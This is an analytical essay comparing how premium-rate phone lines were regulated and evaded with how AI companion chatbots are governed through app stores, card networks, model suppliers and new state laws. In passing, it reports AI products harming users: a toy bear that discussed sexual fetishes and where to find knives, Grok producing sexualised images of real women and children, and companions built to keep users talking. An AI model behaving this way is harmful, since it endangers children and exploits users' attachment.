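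Developers who sell companion apps through Apple usually wait more than 30 days for their money already, because Apple pays them within 45 days of the end of the month in which a customer paid. Google pays in the middle of the following month, so it may hold the money for only two weeks. A company selling on its own website can often get card payments within two or three days. A 30-day hold would therefore add the most delay on the web, where sellers are hardest to trace. It would help customers get refunds from a seller that disappears, but it would not help those who depend on a large, solvent company's product and are happy to keep paying.

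### Lawful speech and the missing hearing

Providers complained that phone companies were suppressing legal speech without anyone having proved a case against it. California's Rule 31 required phone companies to disconnect lines they believed were being used for crime. In December 1987, Judge Wallace Tashima ruled that the state could not apply the rule to message lines. He reasoned that one obscene recording did not make a provider's future recordings obscene, so the state had to prosecute or set up a proper system of permits. The Los Angeles Times' *Dial-a-Porn Wins Ruling on Phone Use* describes his order, which barred phone companies from disconnecting the lines on the ground that their messages were obscene.

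Pacific Bell sued in March 1988 to confirm that it could refuse sex lines on the grounds that they were damaging its reputation, and a spokesman said that it would "prefer to simply disconnect all dial-a-porn", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell Tightens Dial-a-Porn Service Rules*.

An Arizona prosecutor threatened to charge the phone company Mountain Bell if it kept carrying Carlin's messages, and Mountain Bell disconnected Carlin. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit ruled, in a case between the two companies, that the disconnection was the government's act and unconstitutional, but that Mountain Bell could choose on its own to adopt a policy against such messages. That distinction still matters, but government pressure and a company's own choice are hard to separate in practice, because a company that expects trouble from prosecutors will find its own reasons to refuse.

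The law also protected providers' phone service much better than their billing. AT&T's banking customers got more than seven months of proceedings before the company could end their service. A lawful sex line that lost MCI's billing got no proceedings, although losing billing was just as serious for many providers. Britain's newer rules partly address this. Under its draft of the current order, Ofcom could tell phone companies to withhold a provider's money immediately in an urgent case, but then had to hear from the provider and normally reach a decision within three months.

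### App stores

Apple and Google are in a similar position to the long-distance companies, because they carry the app, usually collect the payment and can remove the seller. They also set content rules that no American phone company could have imposed on calls. Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google bans apps that generate content mainly for sexual gratification. Developers answer a questionnaire that determines the app's age rating, and in 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+.

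Enforcement has been uneven. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that Ani, a character xAI released in July 2025, would hold sexual conversations in an app that Apple's store rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Apple left the app in its store. In January 2026 three senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, the social network with the same owner, after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Both apps stayed in the stores while xAI restricted the feature.

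That same month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported dozens of apps in the two stores that could digitally undress people in photographs. Apple removed more than two dozen of them. Small developers were easier to remove than a company with millions of customers. Grok and X had many ordinary uses, so removing them would have affected far more lawful activity, as AT&T's plan to stop paying every 900 supplier would have. Apple also had a financial reason to keep Grok, since its standard 30% commission would give it $9 of each $30 monthly subscription that xAI sold through an iPhone.

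Lawmakers have started to give app stores explicit duties. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed. These laws require a store to determine each account holder's age group, link a minor's account to a parent, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or buys something in it. The store then passes the age group to the developer. California's age-signal law does not require parental consent for each download.

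For companion AI, the age signal matters more than parental consent, because a company that has received an "under 16" signal can't plausibly deny knowing that the user is a minor. Apple objects that the stores would have to collect personal information even from people who only want a weather app. In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door. A law limited to companion and sexual apps would be easier to defend because it would leave other apps alone, much as a separate prefix for sex lines let households block them and keep the rest of their telephone service.

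### Card networks

Companies that sell AI companions on their own websites don't need the app stores, but they usually still need Visa or Mastercard. The card networks put adult websites under the same code as paid telephone information lines, "inbound teleservices", which banks treat as high risk.

Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to certify that sellers of adult content check the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it, and deal with complaints within seven business days. These rules suit filmed performers, but an invented character in a text conversation has no identity document to check, and its replies can't be reviewed in advance because they are written only when the customer sends a message.

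Card networks also monitor disputes. In the United States, Visa now flags a seller when fraud reports and disputed charges reach 1.5% of its transactions and total at least 1,500 in a month. A companion company with 100,000 monthly payments would be flagged at 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. AT&T had the same reason to care about chargebacks. Such a limit discourages hidden charges and difficult cancellations, but not user dependence.

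In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models and pictures, lost its card processor because it allowed explicit AI-generated material. Two months later, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout pressed payment companies over games depicting rape and incest. Valve removed some adult games from its Steam store, and the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult titles from search, including many that nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could harm the brand.

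The developers therefore had no identifiable decision to appeal, which left them worse off than the owners of the sex lines, who at least knew that MCI had refused them. American courts will intervene if an official made the threat. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to drop the advertising site Backpage, and the Supreme Court confirmed the general principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The courts offer little help against a private campaign. It would be a modest improvement if card processors adopted the rule that American phone companies had to follow for 900 programmes, which required them to send notice and allow a week or two to correct the fault before cutting off a programme.

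### Model suppliers

Many companion products run on a language model that another company supplies over the internet. The supplier can withdraw access. It also processes every message, so it could in principle detect a child or a sexual conversation that a phone company would not have heard.

In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the toy company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. The bear discussed sexual fetishes and explained where to find knives and matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. FoloToy resumed sales by the end of the month, after what it described as a safety review, and the bear could use OpenAI's models again.

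OpenAI acted quickly after PIRG published, but by then a toy for children was already in the shops. A phone company that assigned numbers to any firm that applied had the same weakness. British partner checks would have required the gatekeeper to ask at the start who the customers were and what could go wrong. Closer monitoring would catch more problems, but it would mean a second company examining intimate conversations.

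Model suppliers also have no control over companies that build their own models. ByteDance and xAI both do, so Maoxiang and Ani don't rely on an outside model supplier that could object to them.

### Where the chain breaks

A companion company can avoid Apple's and Google's payment systems by selling on the web. Apple lost some of its control in April 2025, when a federal judge ordered it to let American apps send customers to outside payment pages. Apple can still remove an app from its store, but a companion that works in a browser doesn't need an app.

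Cards are harder to replace. After its processor left, Civitai started accepting other payment methods, including cryptocurrency, as Pornhub had done when Visa and Mastercard cut it off in December 2020. No bank can block a cryptocurrency payment, hold it for 30 days or reverse it. But paying this way is awkward enough to put off most casual buyers, so a company that depends on it loses much of its market.

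Open models remove the remaining gatekeepers. Anyone with a good gaming computer can download a model for free, connect it to a program such as SillyTavern, and write a character, with no age check, time limit or content rule. The model's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see how the model is used on a private computer or switch it off. A parent would find no charge on a bill. The sites that distribute the models could remove those built for sexual role-play, but copies would still circulate.

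A determined 16-year-old can run a companion at home, which limits what any age rule can achieve. This matters less for the complaint that companies profit from attachment. Home users may become just as fond of their companions, but no seller gains when they stay up talking, and nobody is testing which goodbye messages keep them in the conversation.

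## How telephone providers got around the rules

Most American protections for callers, including the free preamble and the right to block paid numbers, applied only to services that met the legal definition of pay-per-call. A provider could avoid these rules by designing a service that fell just outside the definition, and after 1993 many did. British providers had the same incentive, but the British definition was of a different kind.

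### What counted as a paid line

The FCC restated the American definition in a 2004 review of its rules. A service was pay-per-call if it met three conditions:

1. It supplied audio information or entertainment, connected callers for live conversation, or charged for anything else on completion of the call.
2. The caller paid by the call or by the minute, and paid more than the charge for carrying the call.
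3. The caller reached it through a 900 number or another prefix chosen by the FCC, which had never chosen one.

Congress exempted phone companies' directory services, which give out telephone numbers. It also exempted services whose customers had accepted the price under a presubscription agreement and, until 1996, services whose prices a phone company had filed with the regulator.

Providers could not escape the rules just by changing numbers to avoid the third condition. An FCC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required any interstate service that met the first two conditions and had no exemption to operate only on a 900 number. A sex line that moved its $2-a-minute charge to an ordinary long-distance number therefore broke the rules. To operate legally on such a number, a provider had to avoid the second condition by charging nothing beyond the price of the call, or qualify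 for an exemption.

British definitions depend more on what a service sells. In the consultation draft of its 2024 order, Ofcom defined a chat line as a service that connects at least three customers who do not know each other's identities beforehand, and a sexual content service as one whose main content serves to arouse the customer. The rules cover both at any price. They cover most other services only if they charge at least 7p a call or minute, including tax, on a premium-rate number, or 10p through another means of payment. A line selling friendly one-to-one conversation has only one customer on the call, so it is not a chat line under this definition, but it would normally charge enough for the rules to apply.

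Ofcom added these categories over time. Its *Premium Rate Services Condition*, an earlier rule, covered services priced above 10p and a list of others at any price. Sexual services joined the list on 8 March 2007, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Until then, a sex line charging 10p a minute or less could escape control. An hour on such a line cost at most £6, but a child could hear the same things on it as on a line charging £1.50 a minute.

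The draft order also exempted calls that end on a foreign network and services that a phone company supplies itself. Talkabout, the chat line that started the British controversy, would probably have qualified for the second exemption because BT ran it on its own network.

### Sham agreements on toll-free numbers

The presubscription exemption was meant for customers who had signed up in advance, such as subscribers to a stock-price service. Some providers instead signed people up during the call. They advertised toll-free 800 numbers, and callers agreed to the charges aloud. The provider then identified the caller's telephone number with Automatic Number Identification, a technology similar to caller ID, and charged that line.

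The person who agreed might be a child or a guest, and the provider often gave the line subscriber no working way to stop them. In 1996 the FTC called these arrangements sham agreements. Blocking 900 numbers did not help, because the calls went to 800 numbers, which customers could not block.

Congress responded in 1996 by requiring a written agreement before a provider could put information charges from a toll-free call on a phone bill. The Code of Federal Regulations now also allows an electronic agreement. The agreement must state the rate and the provider's name, address and telephone number, and promise at least one billing cycle's notice of any price increase. The customer must also use a personal identification number to reach the service. A caller can still pay by card during the call, after a free introductory message.

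An identification number protects the subscriber only if the subscriber receives it. If a provider reads out the number to whoever calls, that shows only that somebody called. The FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998), a proposal to widen the 900-Number Rule, would have required providers to send the terms and the number to the person responsible for the bill before supplying anything.

By then some sellers could bill people without a call. People who entered a sweepstakes wrote a telephone number on the form, their own or someone else's, and a monthly charge appeared on that line's bill. Psychic lines enrolled people in "psychic clubs" with recurring fees after a single call. Regulators called adding unauthorised charges to phone bills "cramming". In 2000 the FCC penalised Long Distance Direct for charges that included membership of a psychic hotline.

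Cramming depended on billing aggregators, firms that collected charges from many sellers and passed them to the local phone company in a single format. The phone company might know the aggregator but not the seller. The FTC proposed making aggregators liable for violations they knew or should have known about. It also proposed requiring billing companies to cancel a disputed charge unless they could prove the customer had authorised it. The FTC never adopted the proposal, and its rule still covers only 900 numbers.

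### Prices hidden in long-distance and foreign calls

A provider could also charge nothing for its service and take a share of the price of the call. In the FCC's "classic scenario", callers paid a phone company's high long-distance rate, and the company paid the provider a commission for the traffic. Because callers apparently paid only for transmission, the service did not meet the definition's second condition. It needed no preamble, and the charge appeared among ordinary calls on the bill.

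Foreign numbers made this far more profitable. When an American dialled abroad, the American phone company paid the foreign one a fee, called a settlement, to complete the call. LincMad's *International “Telesleaze” Prefixes*, a hobbyist's guide to these numbers, explains that settlements could reach $1 to $2 a minute, while carrying the call to the foreign country might cost 5 or 10 cents. The sex line put its equipment where calls entered the country, so completing them cost the foreign phone company almost nothing. At $1 a minute, a 20-minute call gave that company $20 to share with the sex line.

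Callers paid about $1 a minute for Caribbean numbers and up to about $6 for some others. Many Caribbean numbers looked American because they had a three-digit area code and needed no international prefix. Some advertisements called them free, meaning only that callers paid nothing beyond the international rate. In a case against Daniel Lubell, the FTC alleged that a supposed free vacation sweepstakes led people to call Guyana or the Caribbean without realising it. Callers were told that the travel tips cost nothing, while the operators took part of the foreign phone company's revenue.

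A household could stop these calls only by blocking every international number, including relatives' numbers. It also could not use the 1992 Act's procedure for disputing bills, which covered purchases charged to a phone bill but not charges for the calls themselves.

An FCC staff letter in 1995 stated that such arrangements were unlawful. In 1996 the commission tentatively concluded that any payment from a phone company to a provider proved that callers were paying for more than transmission. That conclusion would have forced these services onto 900 numbers. The FTC supported the idea, partly because customers would then recognise an expensive number before dialling it.

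Phone companies also paid commissions to many other businesses, including hotels, hospitals, universities, airports and payphone operators, for calls made on their premises. A rule against all shared payments would have covered those payments too. In 2001 the FCC ruled, in a dispute between AT&T and Jefferson Telephone, that sharing revenue with a chat line did not by itself make a phone company's conduct unreasonable. In 2004 the FCC dropped its tentative conclusion and asked for comments on what to do instead.

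By then the trade in foreign numbers had mostly died. LincMad dates its decline to about 2001 and attributes it to cheaper international calls, which left less money to share, and to government embarrassment. The Pacific state of Tuvalu gave up its sex-line income and earned money from its internet suffix, .tv, instead. This is one enthusiast's account, but the price explanation is convincing because the business had no income other than call charges.

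### Modems that dialled Madagascar

In the late 1990s most home internet users connected through a modem that dialled a local number. "Dialler" programs made the modem hang up and call an expensive number instead. In 1997 the FTC obtained an order against Audiotex Connection, whose software allegedly connected people to a number in Moldova without telling them. They could end the call only by switching off the computer.

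The largest American case concerned Verity International and a related company, Automatic Communications. The Second Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Verity International, Ltd* (2006) describes how the scheme worked:

1. A visitor to an adult website clicked through the terms and downloaded the dialler.
2. The program disconnected the modem and called a number assigned to Madagascar.
3. AT&T carried the call to London, where another carrier delivered it to an internet server in Britain. The call never reached Madagascar.
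4. The server connected the visitor to the website.
5. AT&T charged the line subscriber for a call to Madagascar, and the companies shared the money with the website and the firm that distributed the dialler.

According to the FTC, the price was $3.99 a minute, about fifty times the rate of about 8 cents for the call to London that had actually taken place. Half an hour on the site cost almost $120.

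The website's visitors had agreed to pay, but the bills went to the line subscribers, who often had not. Some discovered that a child had downloaded the program. Billings for these Madagascar numbers rose from $1.6 million in the twelve months before January 2000 to $29 million in roughly the next seven months. Over the same periods, the share that AT&T refunded rose from 8% to 38%. AT&T's bills also warned that customers who did not pay might lose their local service. In 1992 Congress had banned that threat for 900 calls, but these calls appeared on the bills as ordinary long-distance charges.

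AT&T ended the arrangement in July 2000. Sprint then agreed to carry the calls but not to bill for them, so Verity sent its own bills, 91,683 by September. More than a quarter of the recipients contacted the company. Its call centre was so understaffed that callers gave up on 72% of calls, and staff told those who got through that the charges were valid and that they had to pay. *Federal Trade Commission v. Verity International, Ltd., et al*, Samson's summary of the trial court's first ruling, reports that the FTC received 548 complaints between 18 and 22 September. Some came from people who had blocked both 900 and international calls, and others from people who said their computer had been off at the time.

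Verity's defence relied on an old rule of telephone law that subscribers must pay the rates a phone company has filed with the FCC, whoever makes the call. The Second Circuit accepted the rule but reasoned that customers were paying for adult entertainment, while the filed rates covered only the carrying of calls. Verity also argued that anyone allowed to use a computer had apparent authority to buy things on the subscriber's account. The court answered that a computer has many uses and that people do not ordinarily think of it as a means of payment.

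The appeals court upheld Verity's liability in March 2006 but sent back the $17.9 million award because the trial judge had based it on customers' losses instead of the defendants' wrongful gains. AT&T and others had taken a share before any money reached Verity, and some customers had wanted the service. In 2007 the defendants settled by giving up their claim to just over $1.6 million that had been frozen, as the FTC reported. The appeals court had already upheld a permanent ban on their selling such services to Americans.

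The ruling established that a telephone number does not prove consent to a purchase. The scheme had ended before the ruling, when Sprint withdrew in September 2000, shortly before the FTC sued.

Ofcom's *Conditions regulating Premium Rate Services* proposed the more direct approach of regulating dialler software by name, whatever number it dialled and whatever the call cost. The proposal excluded the ordinary software that connected people to their internet provider. Naming dialler software worked while people used modems, but broadband then made both the software and the rule obsolete.

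### Recorded chat after the live lines closed

British providers found a simpler gap in the rules. The compensation scheme that ended group chat lines applied only to live services, and callers moved to virtual chat lines. The average call to these lines cost about £2, according to The Independent.

That average suggests that callers had moved to a service that had fewer protections but also did less damage. A £2 call cost far less than the bills of £1,000 or more that group lines had produced. ICSTIS received 210 complaints in half a year, about one for every 36,000 calls. A low average doesn't rule out a few callers with ruinous bills, and some of the complaints were about such bills.

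The United States had no such gap, because the first condition of its definition covered both recorded and live services. Britain still distinguishes between the two. The final version of the 2024 order, as listed by Ofcom, deals with virtual chat in a separate article and does not subject virtual chat to the £40 limit on live calls.

### Free chat lines paid for by other phone companies

Another way around the rules was to stop charging callers for the chat line. Long-distance companies have traditionally paid a per-minute fee to the local phone company at the receiving end of a call. Regulators let rural companies charge more because they had few customers and long lines to maintain. Some rural companies attracted adult chat lines and free conference services, which brought in far more calls than the local population could, and shared the fees with them. The industry called this "traffic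 pumping".

At 5 cents a minute, 10 million minutes of calls a month would earn $500,000. Callers with unlimited long-distance plans paid nothing extra, so the service had no price to announce and callers had no charge to dispute. Blocking 900 numbers did not affect the service.

Long-distance companies paid instead. Casey (2009), in *Google to FCC*, reported AT&T's claim that the practice cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Google also blocked calls to some rural areas on Google Voice, its free calling service, because of the cost. After AT&T complained that Google was blocking calls that a traditional phone company had to carry, Google told the FCC that it had narrowed its block to fewer than 100 numbers. Both companies wanted to pay less, so their figures should be read with some caution.

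In November 2011 the FCC set a test for traffic pumping. A local phone company met it if it shared revenue with a service that drew in calls and either received at least three times as many long-distance minutes as it sent out or more than doubled its traffic within a year. Companies that met the test had to cut their fees to the level of a large local phone company with low rates. The FCC also began to phase out most of these fees for all companies. The pumping companies turned to the remaining charges for carrying calls to remote exchanges. In 2019 the FCC made the pumping companies pay those charges themselves, and it extended the test to some companies that had no revenue-sharing agreement but received at least six times as many minutes as they sent. In 2023 it extended the rules to internet-based phone companies that had joined the chain of companies handling the calls.

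These orders protected long-distance companies' money and, indirectly, the customers who had been paying for other people's calls, but they did not restrict who could call. A child with an unlimited plan could call a free adult line for as long as the fees kept it open, and no charge would appear on the bill to alert a parent.

### Did strict rules push callers somewhere worse?

The FCC was concerned in 2004 that paid services had "migrated increasingly outside the pay-per-call setting", costing customers their protections. Its complaint counts for roughly the first six months of that year are the obvious place to test the idea:

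| Subject of complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Mentioned a toll-free number | 4,933 |
| Mentioned a 900 number | at least 275 |
| Modem redirected to an international number | 265 |

The toll-free total includes every complaint that mentioned a toll-free number, and a complaint about something else might quote a company's 800 helpline, so the total is not decisive. The FCC did not publish a breakdown, but if one in eighteen of these complaints concerned a paid information service, those would have roughly equalled the complaints about 900 numbers.

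The modem figure is more useful because it shows that a new practice, which the FCC had counted separately only since 2001, was producing almost as many complaints as the entire 900 system. But the 900 business had shrunk by more than half since 1999, and neither count shows how many people used each kind of service, so the risk to a single customer is unknown. One modem complaint came from a father in Salt Lake City who received a $289 bill after his 12-year-old son used the internet, even though he had blocked long-distance calls and kept his credit cards from the boy.

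Earlier figures fit the theory better because they show changes over time. The 900-Number Rule took effect in November 1993. Pay-per-call services fell to sixteenth among the National Consumers League's complaint categories in 1994, but rose to twelfth by 1996. That year, according to the FTC, the League received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers. Phone companies and state officials also reported that complaints about 900 numbers had fallen sharply while other complaints grew. Soon after the rule took effect, the abuse evidently moved to numbers it did not cover.

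Providers instead told the FTC that they left because customers disputed too many 900 charges and long-distance companies charged too much to carry the calls. At AT&T's 2002 rates of 35 cents a minute plus 12% of the price, a provider charging $1 a minute would have paid AT&T almost half its income, while one charging $4.99 would have paid less than a fifth. High carriage costs could therefore have driven out cheap services, but they are a much weaker explanation for why expensive psychic and sex lines left.

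Consumer groups replied that other numbers were cheaper for providers because customers there had no right to dispute a charge. The two explanations overlap, because a refund right costs sellers money through both honest complaints and customers who falsely deny making a call. Either loss encourages providers to move to numbers without that right.

Some abuse continued on 900 numbers despite the strict rules. In 2002 the FTC charged a company that had emailed people telling them they had won a PlayStation 2. When they tried to claim the prize, software connected their modems to an adult site through a 900 number.

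There is strong evidence that providers moved, and fairly strong evidence that complaints followed them. There is little evidence about customers who knowingly chose a less protected service, because satisfied callers do not complain. The FCC's own record was also limited. Only 15 parties, most of them from the industry, responded when it sought new comments in 2003, compared with 38 in 1996.

The FCC had proposed a remedy in 1996, and raised it again in 2004, that would require a written agreement or payment by card or direct remittance for every paid information service outside the 900 range except directory services. The 2020 edition of the rules still defined pay-per-call services by their use of 900 numbers. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), an order repealing obsolete rules, listed just one expired paragraph of the pay-per-call rules for removal. The detailed protections therefore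 remain in force for a range of numbers that few businesses still use.

### How laws define a companion chatbot

The telephone definitions barely cover companion AI. A companion app has no 900 number, and it does not count as a British chat line because only one customer takes part in each conversation. Ofcom's order applies if the customer pays through a phone bill but not by card. Legislators have therefore written new definitions, which differ mainly in how much they require for a chatbot to be covered.

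| Law | What brings a chatbot within it | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | It simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining personal conversation | Customer service, productivity and research tools |
| California's SB 243 | It gives human-like replies and can meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Customer service, limited game characters, simple voice assistants |
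| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | It simulates human conversation and interaction | Business uses and narrow functions |
| New York's second law, from January 2027 | It is generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation | Customer service, narrow research or technical tools, internal business use |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | It shares users' content, searches several sites or generates pornography | Private chatbots that do none of these |

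New York's first law resembles the pay-per-call definition because it covers only products that meet several conditions at once. A company could stop its companion from asking unprompted questions about feelings and argue that the law no longer applies, even though the character would still remember the user and flirt. But that change would remove one of the features that worried legislators, whereas hiding a sex line's price in a foreign call left the customer no better off.

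The broader wording in the five states that Tobey and colleagues list leaves less room for this argument. But it also covers many products that nobody uses for company, so it depends more on its exclusions. The FCC faced the same choice with shared revenue, because a rule broad enough to cover every disguised sex line would also have covered hotels and airports.

### General assistants, games and wellness apps

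Most people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner may be using one that wasn't sold for that purpose. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If 2% of them treated it as a companion, that would be 14 million people, compared with the roughly 12 million who were using Character.AI when it filed for bankruptcy.

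A test based on a product's main purpose would miss general assistants that also act as companions. Ofcom uses such a test when it defines a chat line as a service whose "principal feature" is connecting callers. This works well for telephone services because each line generally offers one thing. The GUARD Act's sponsors accepted a similar limit when they left general models out of its age checks. California's test is based on what a chatbot can do, so it is harder for the provider of a general assistant to rely on its marketing. A provider could still argue that its assistant does not sustain a relationship, but that argument becomes weaker as assistants remember more.

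New York's second law avoids much of this dispute by restricting particular features, such as claims to have feelings, in any chatbot it covers, so a teenager gets the same protection when using a homework assistant as when using a virtual girlfriend. But as technology companies complain, a law that covers every assistant can also restrict useful functions.

Games are the most common explicit exception. All twelve state companion laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or narrow functions, such as a limited video game feature, according to Tobey and colleagues. The exception makes sense for a shopkeeper in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords, but less clearly for a romance game whose characters generate their own replies, remember the player and sell further chapters. California exempts a game character only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual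 conduct, so calling a companion a game does not by itself exempt it.

American regulators had learned the same lesson from directory services. In 1993 the FCC warned that a phone company could not shield a paid information service from the rules by offering it through a directory number. By 2003 phone companies wanted the exemption for directory services to cover "enhanced" services that also offered news, wake-up calls and travel information. An exemption defined by a label tends to attract products that only loosely fit it, so its limits need to describe what the product does.

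"Wellness" is another such label. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight further state laws that cover only chatbots designed to provide mental health care or presented as able to provide it. An app that calls itself a supportive friend or wellness coach and disclaims any treatment may stay outside these laws while talking to the same unhappy people. It may still be a companion under the broader laws, which apply based on how a chatbot converses. The label is not always a way to avoid regulation. Flourish, the wellbeing app in the study of farewells, was the only one of the six that never tried to keep users talking when they were leaving.

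Free services create a different kind of gap in the rules, as traffic pumping did. Spending caps, price notices and refund rights protect people who pay, so if advertisers pay instead, a user can spend four hours a day with a companion and none of these protections will apply. The state laws on disclosure, suicide and protections for minors apply whether or not the user pays, and in this respect they are broader than the American telephone rules ever were.

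### Overseas sites and open models

New York's second law applies to users in the state wherever the company is based. On paper this improves on the telephone rules, since American law left foreign numbers outside the 900 system and Ofcom's draft exempted calls that end abroad. But a foreign website is a more attractive way around the rules than a foreign sex line was. An overseas call cost several dollars a minute and appeared on the bill with the name of the country, while an overseas companion can cost the same as a local one, or nothing.

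The study of searches for pornography sites found that interest shifted to a site without age checks. This is better evidence than the FCC's complaint counts that users move to services outside the rules. People who want a companion may be less likely to switch, because they would have to give up a character they have a history with. New users have no such tie, so they are the most likely to start with a service outside the rules.

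Britain's domestic law also has a gap. The Online Safety Act generally leaves out private chatbots, as the law firm RPC explains in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*. A hobbyist site where users share characters they have written could therefore have duties that a large commercial app selling private friendship does not. The Act makes this distinction because it was written for social media, where the danger was other users. The government has promised to extend the Act, but only to illegal content, and most manipulative or clingy conversation is legal.

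The companion laws place duties on whoever operates a chatbot or offers it to the public. Someone who runs a downloaded open model at home is both the operator and the only user. The model's developer may have published a general tool with no character attached, which leaves no company to give notices or limit features. The laws can still cover a business that sells access to the same model through a website, because it is an operator like any other.

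Legislators could place duties on developers who publish models, but this would repeat the problem of shared revenue on a larger scale, because companies and researchers build translation tools, coding assistants and medical software on the same models. A narrower rule could cover anyone who distributes a model specially adapted for sexual or romantic role-play, or a ready-made package of model and character. Ofcom took a similar approach to diallers, naming the harmful software and leaving ordinary internet connections alone.

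## Fines, bans and court cases: what enforcement achieved

Congress passed its dial-a-porn law in 1983, but judges kept setting aside the rules for providers, so prosecutors could hardly punish anyone for ignoring them. The first penalties came years later.

### The first American penalties

In 1987 two Utah providers that had ignored the FCC's rules pleaded guilty to charges brought by the Justice Department and received $50,000 fines. The FCC obtained its own first penalty in 1988, when Audio Enterprises, a company in Mill Valley, California, agreed to pay $50,000 and not to offer its messages unless it restricted them to adults (Los Angeles Times, *FCC Forces Company to Stop Dial-a-Porn, Pay Fine of $50,000*). A group of parents had complained that their children experimented sexually after hearing a message on the company's 900 number, and that one child had been molested.

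Whether the $50,000 fine hurt the company depends on how much of the call price it kept. In 11 months it took more than 3 million calls at 50 cents for the first minute and 35 cents for each additional minute, so callers paid at least $1.5 million. If the company had the terms AT&T offered providers of 900-number lines in early 1988, it received only 2 to 5 cents a call, or $60,000 to $150,000 in total. The fine would then have taken between a third and five-sixths of its income. The phone company would have kept at least $1.35 million, and it paid nothing under the agreement.

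The FCC also tried to stop the company's president, Wendy King, from carrying on under another name. The agreement required any other dial-a-porn firm connected with her to keep children out, and the FCC still had a case open against one such firm, Intercambio of San Jose.

In the 1990s the FTC took over most of the enforcement. In 1991 it reached settlements with several companies that had advertised 900 numbers to young children, but it could not then fine a company for a first offence of this kind. The 900-Number Rule of 1993 allowed it to seek a penalty for any violation. Refunds could be quick when the phone companies cooperated. The FTC sued Audiotex Connection, the company behind the Moldova dialler, in February 1997, and by November it had arranged refunds of about $2.74 million for some 38,000 customers, or roughly $72 each.

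These cases show how fast the FTC could act against a company it had found, but not what share of offenders it found. The decade's total penalties are also hard to establish. Complaints about 900 numbers fell after 1993, but providers were then moving to other numbers, so the fall is not clear evidence that enforcement worked.

### The Miss Cleo settlement

The largest American case involved two Florida companies, Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network, which sold telephone psychic readings through television advertisements featuring Miss Cleo, a supposed psychic with a Caribbean accent. In three years they billed an estimated $1 billion through 900 numbers and credit cards and collected about half of it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Miss Cleo Settles for $500 Million*.

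The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in February 2002, named both companies and two of their officers. The advertisements promised free readings, but callers ended up on a 900 number that cost about $5 a minute, or $300 an hour. ABC News' *Feds Accuse Miss Cleo Hot Lines of Fraud* also reported an allegation that the companies trained their readers to prolong calls and fired those whose calls were too short. Staff allegedly answered questions about the price with threats and abuse.

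Among the American cases, this allegation about training comes closest to the British rule against prolonging calls. But the FTC's charges concerned false promises, hidden prices, unwanted sales calls and mishandled billing disputes. If the companies had advertised their price honestly, the same training would probably not have broken the 900-Number Rule.

The companies settled within nine months. The FTC announced that they would leave the pay-per-call business, pay the agency $5 million, return uncashed cheques and cancel an estimated $500 million in unpaid bills. Reuters (2002) put the average charge at $60, so the cancelled bills would cover about 8 million charges.

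The companies gave up $500 million in debt that customers had already refused or failed to pay. If they could have recovered 10 cents in the dollar, this cost them $50 million. The $5 million fine was 1% of what customers had paid, and those customers got nothing back except the returned cheques. The settlement also protected millions of people from debt collectors, which probably mattered more to them than the size of the fine.

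Twenty-three states helped the FTC, and some had already brought their own cases. In Missouri the companies and two officers pleaded guilty to criminal charges, according to Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties. A court ordered them to cancel about $18.8 million in bills and to pay a $20,000 fine, $56,000 in restitution and $24,000 in costs. These payments totaled about half of 1% of the cancelled debt. Connecticut's settlement was worth $1.9 million to its residents (CBS News' *Miss Cleo Didn't Predict This*).

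The order to leave the business also cost the companies less than it would have a few years earlier, because AT&T was about to stop billing for all 900 numbers. Anyone planning a new psychic line would have learned that they might have to close after three years but could keep most of the money they had collected.

### British fines and the firms that did not pay them

Britain at first enforced its rules through contracts rather than fines. ICSTIS, the first regulator, ruled on complaints about recorded services, and BT could then use its contract with the provider to withdraw the lines. By July 1988 BT had done this to 15 services, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988), and other providers had closed their services voluntarily after hearing of complaints. About 11,000 lines were operating the following year. One service could use several lines, so these figures don't give an exact rate,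 but BT had clearly cut off very few.

Later regulators imposed much larger fines. PhonepayPlus fined companies a record £5.3 million in 2009/10, twice the previous year's total, while complaints fell by 52%, according to The Fonecast's *Premium rate telephone regulator reveals successes in annual report* (2010).

Collecting the fines was harder. Mobile Industry Review's *UK Regulator discovers unscrupulous service providers (shock horror)* reproduces a PhonepayPlus notice from about this time. Of 15 recent unpaid fines, 11 were unpaid because a company had become insolvent, and these made up 97% of the money owed. Seven of the 11 resulted from the collapse of two phone networks, and the other four from the insolvency of individual providers. PhonepayPlus believed that some providers were setting up "shell companies", businesses with no real assets, to escape its penalties. The trade site's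 writer said everyone in the industry had known this for years.

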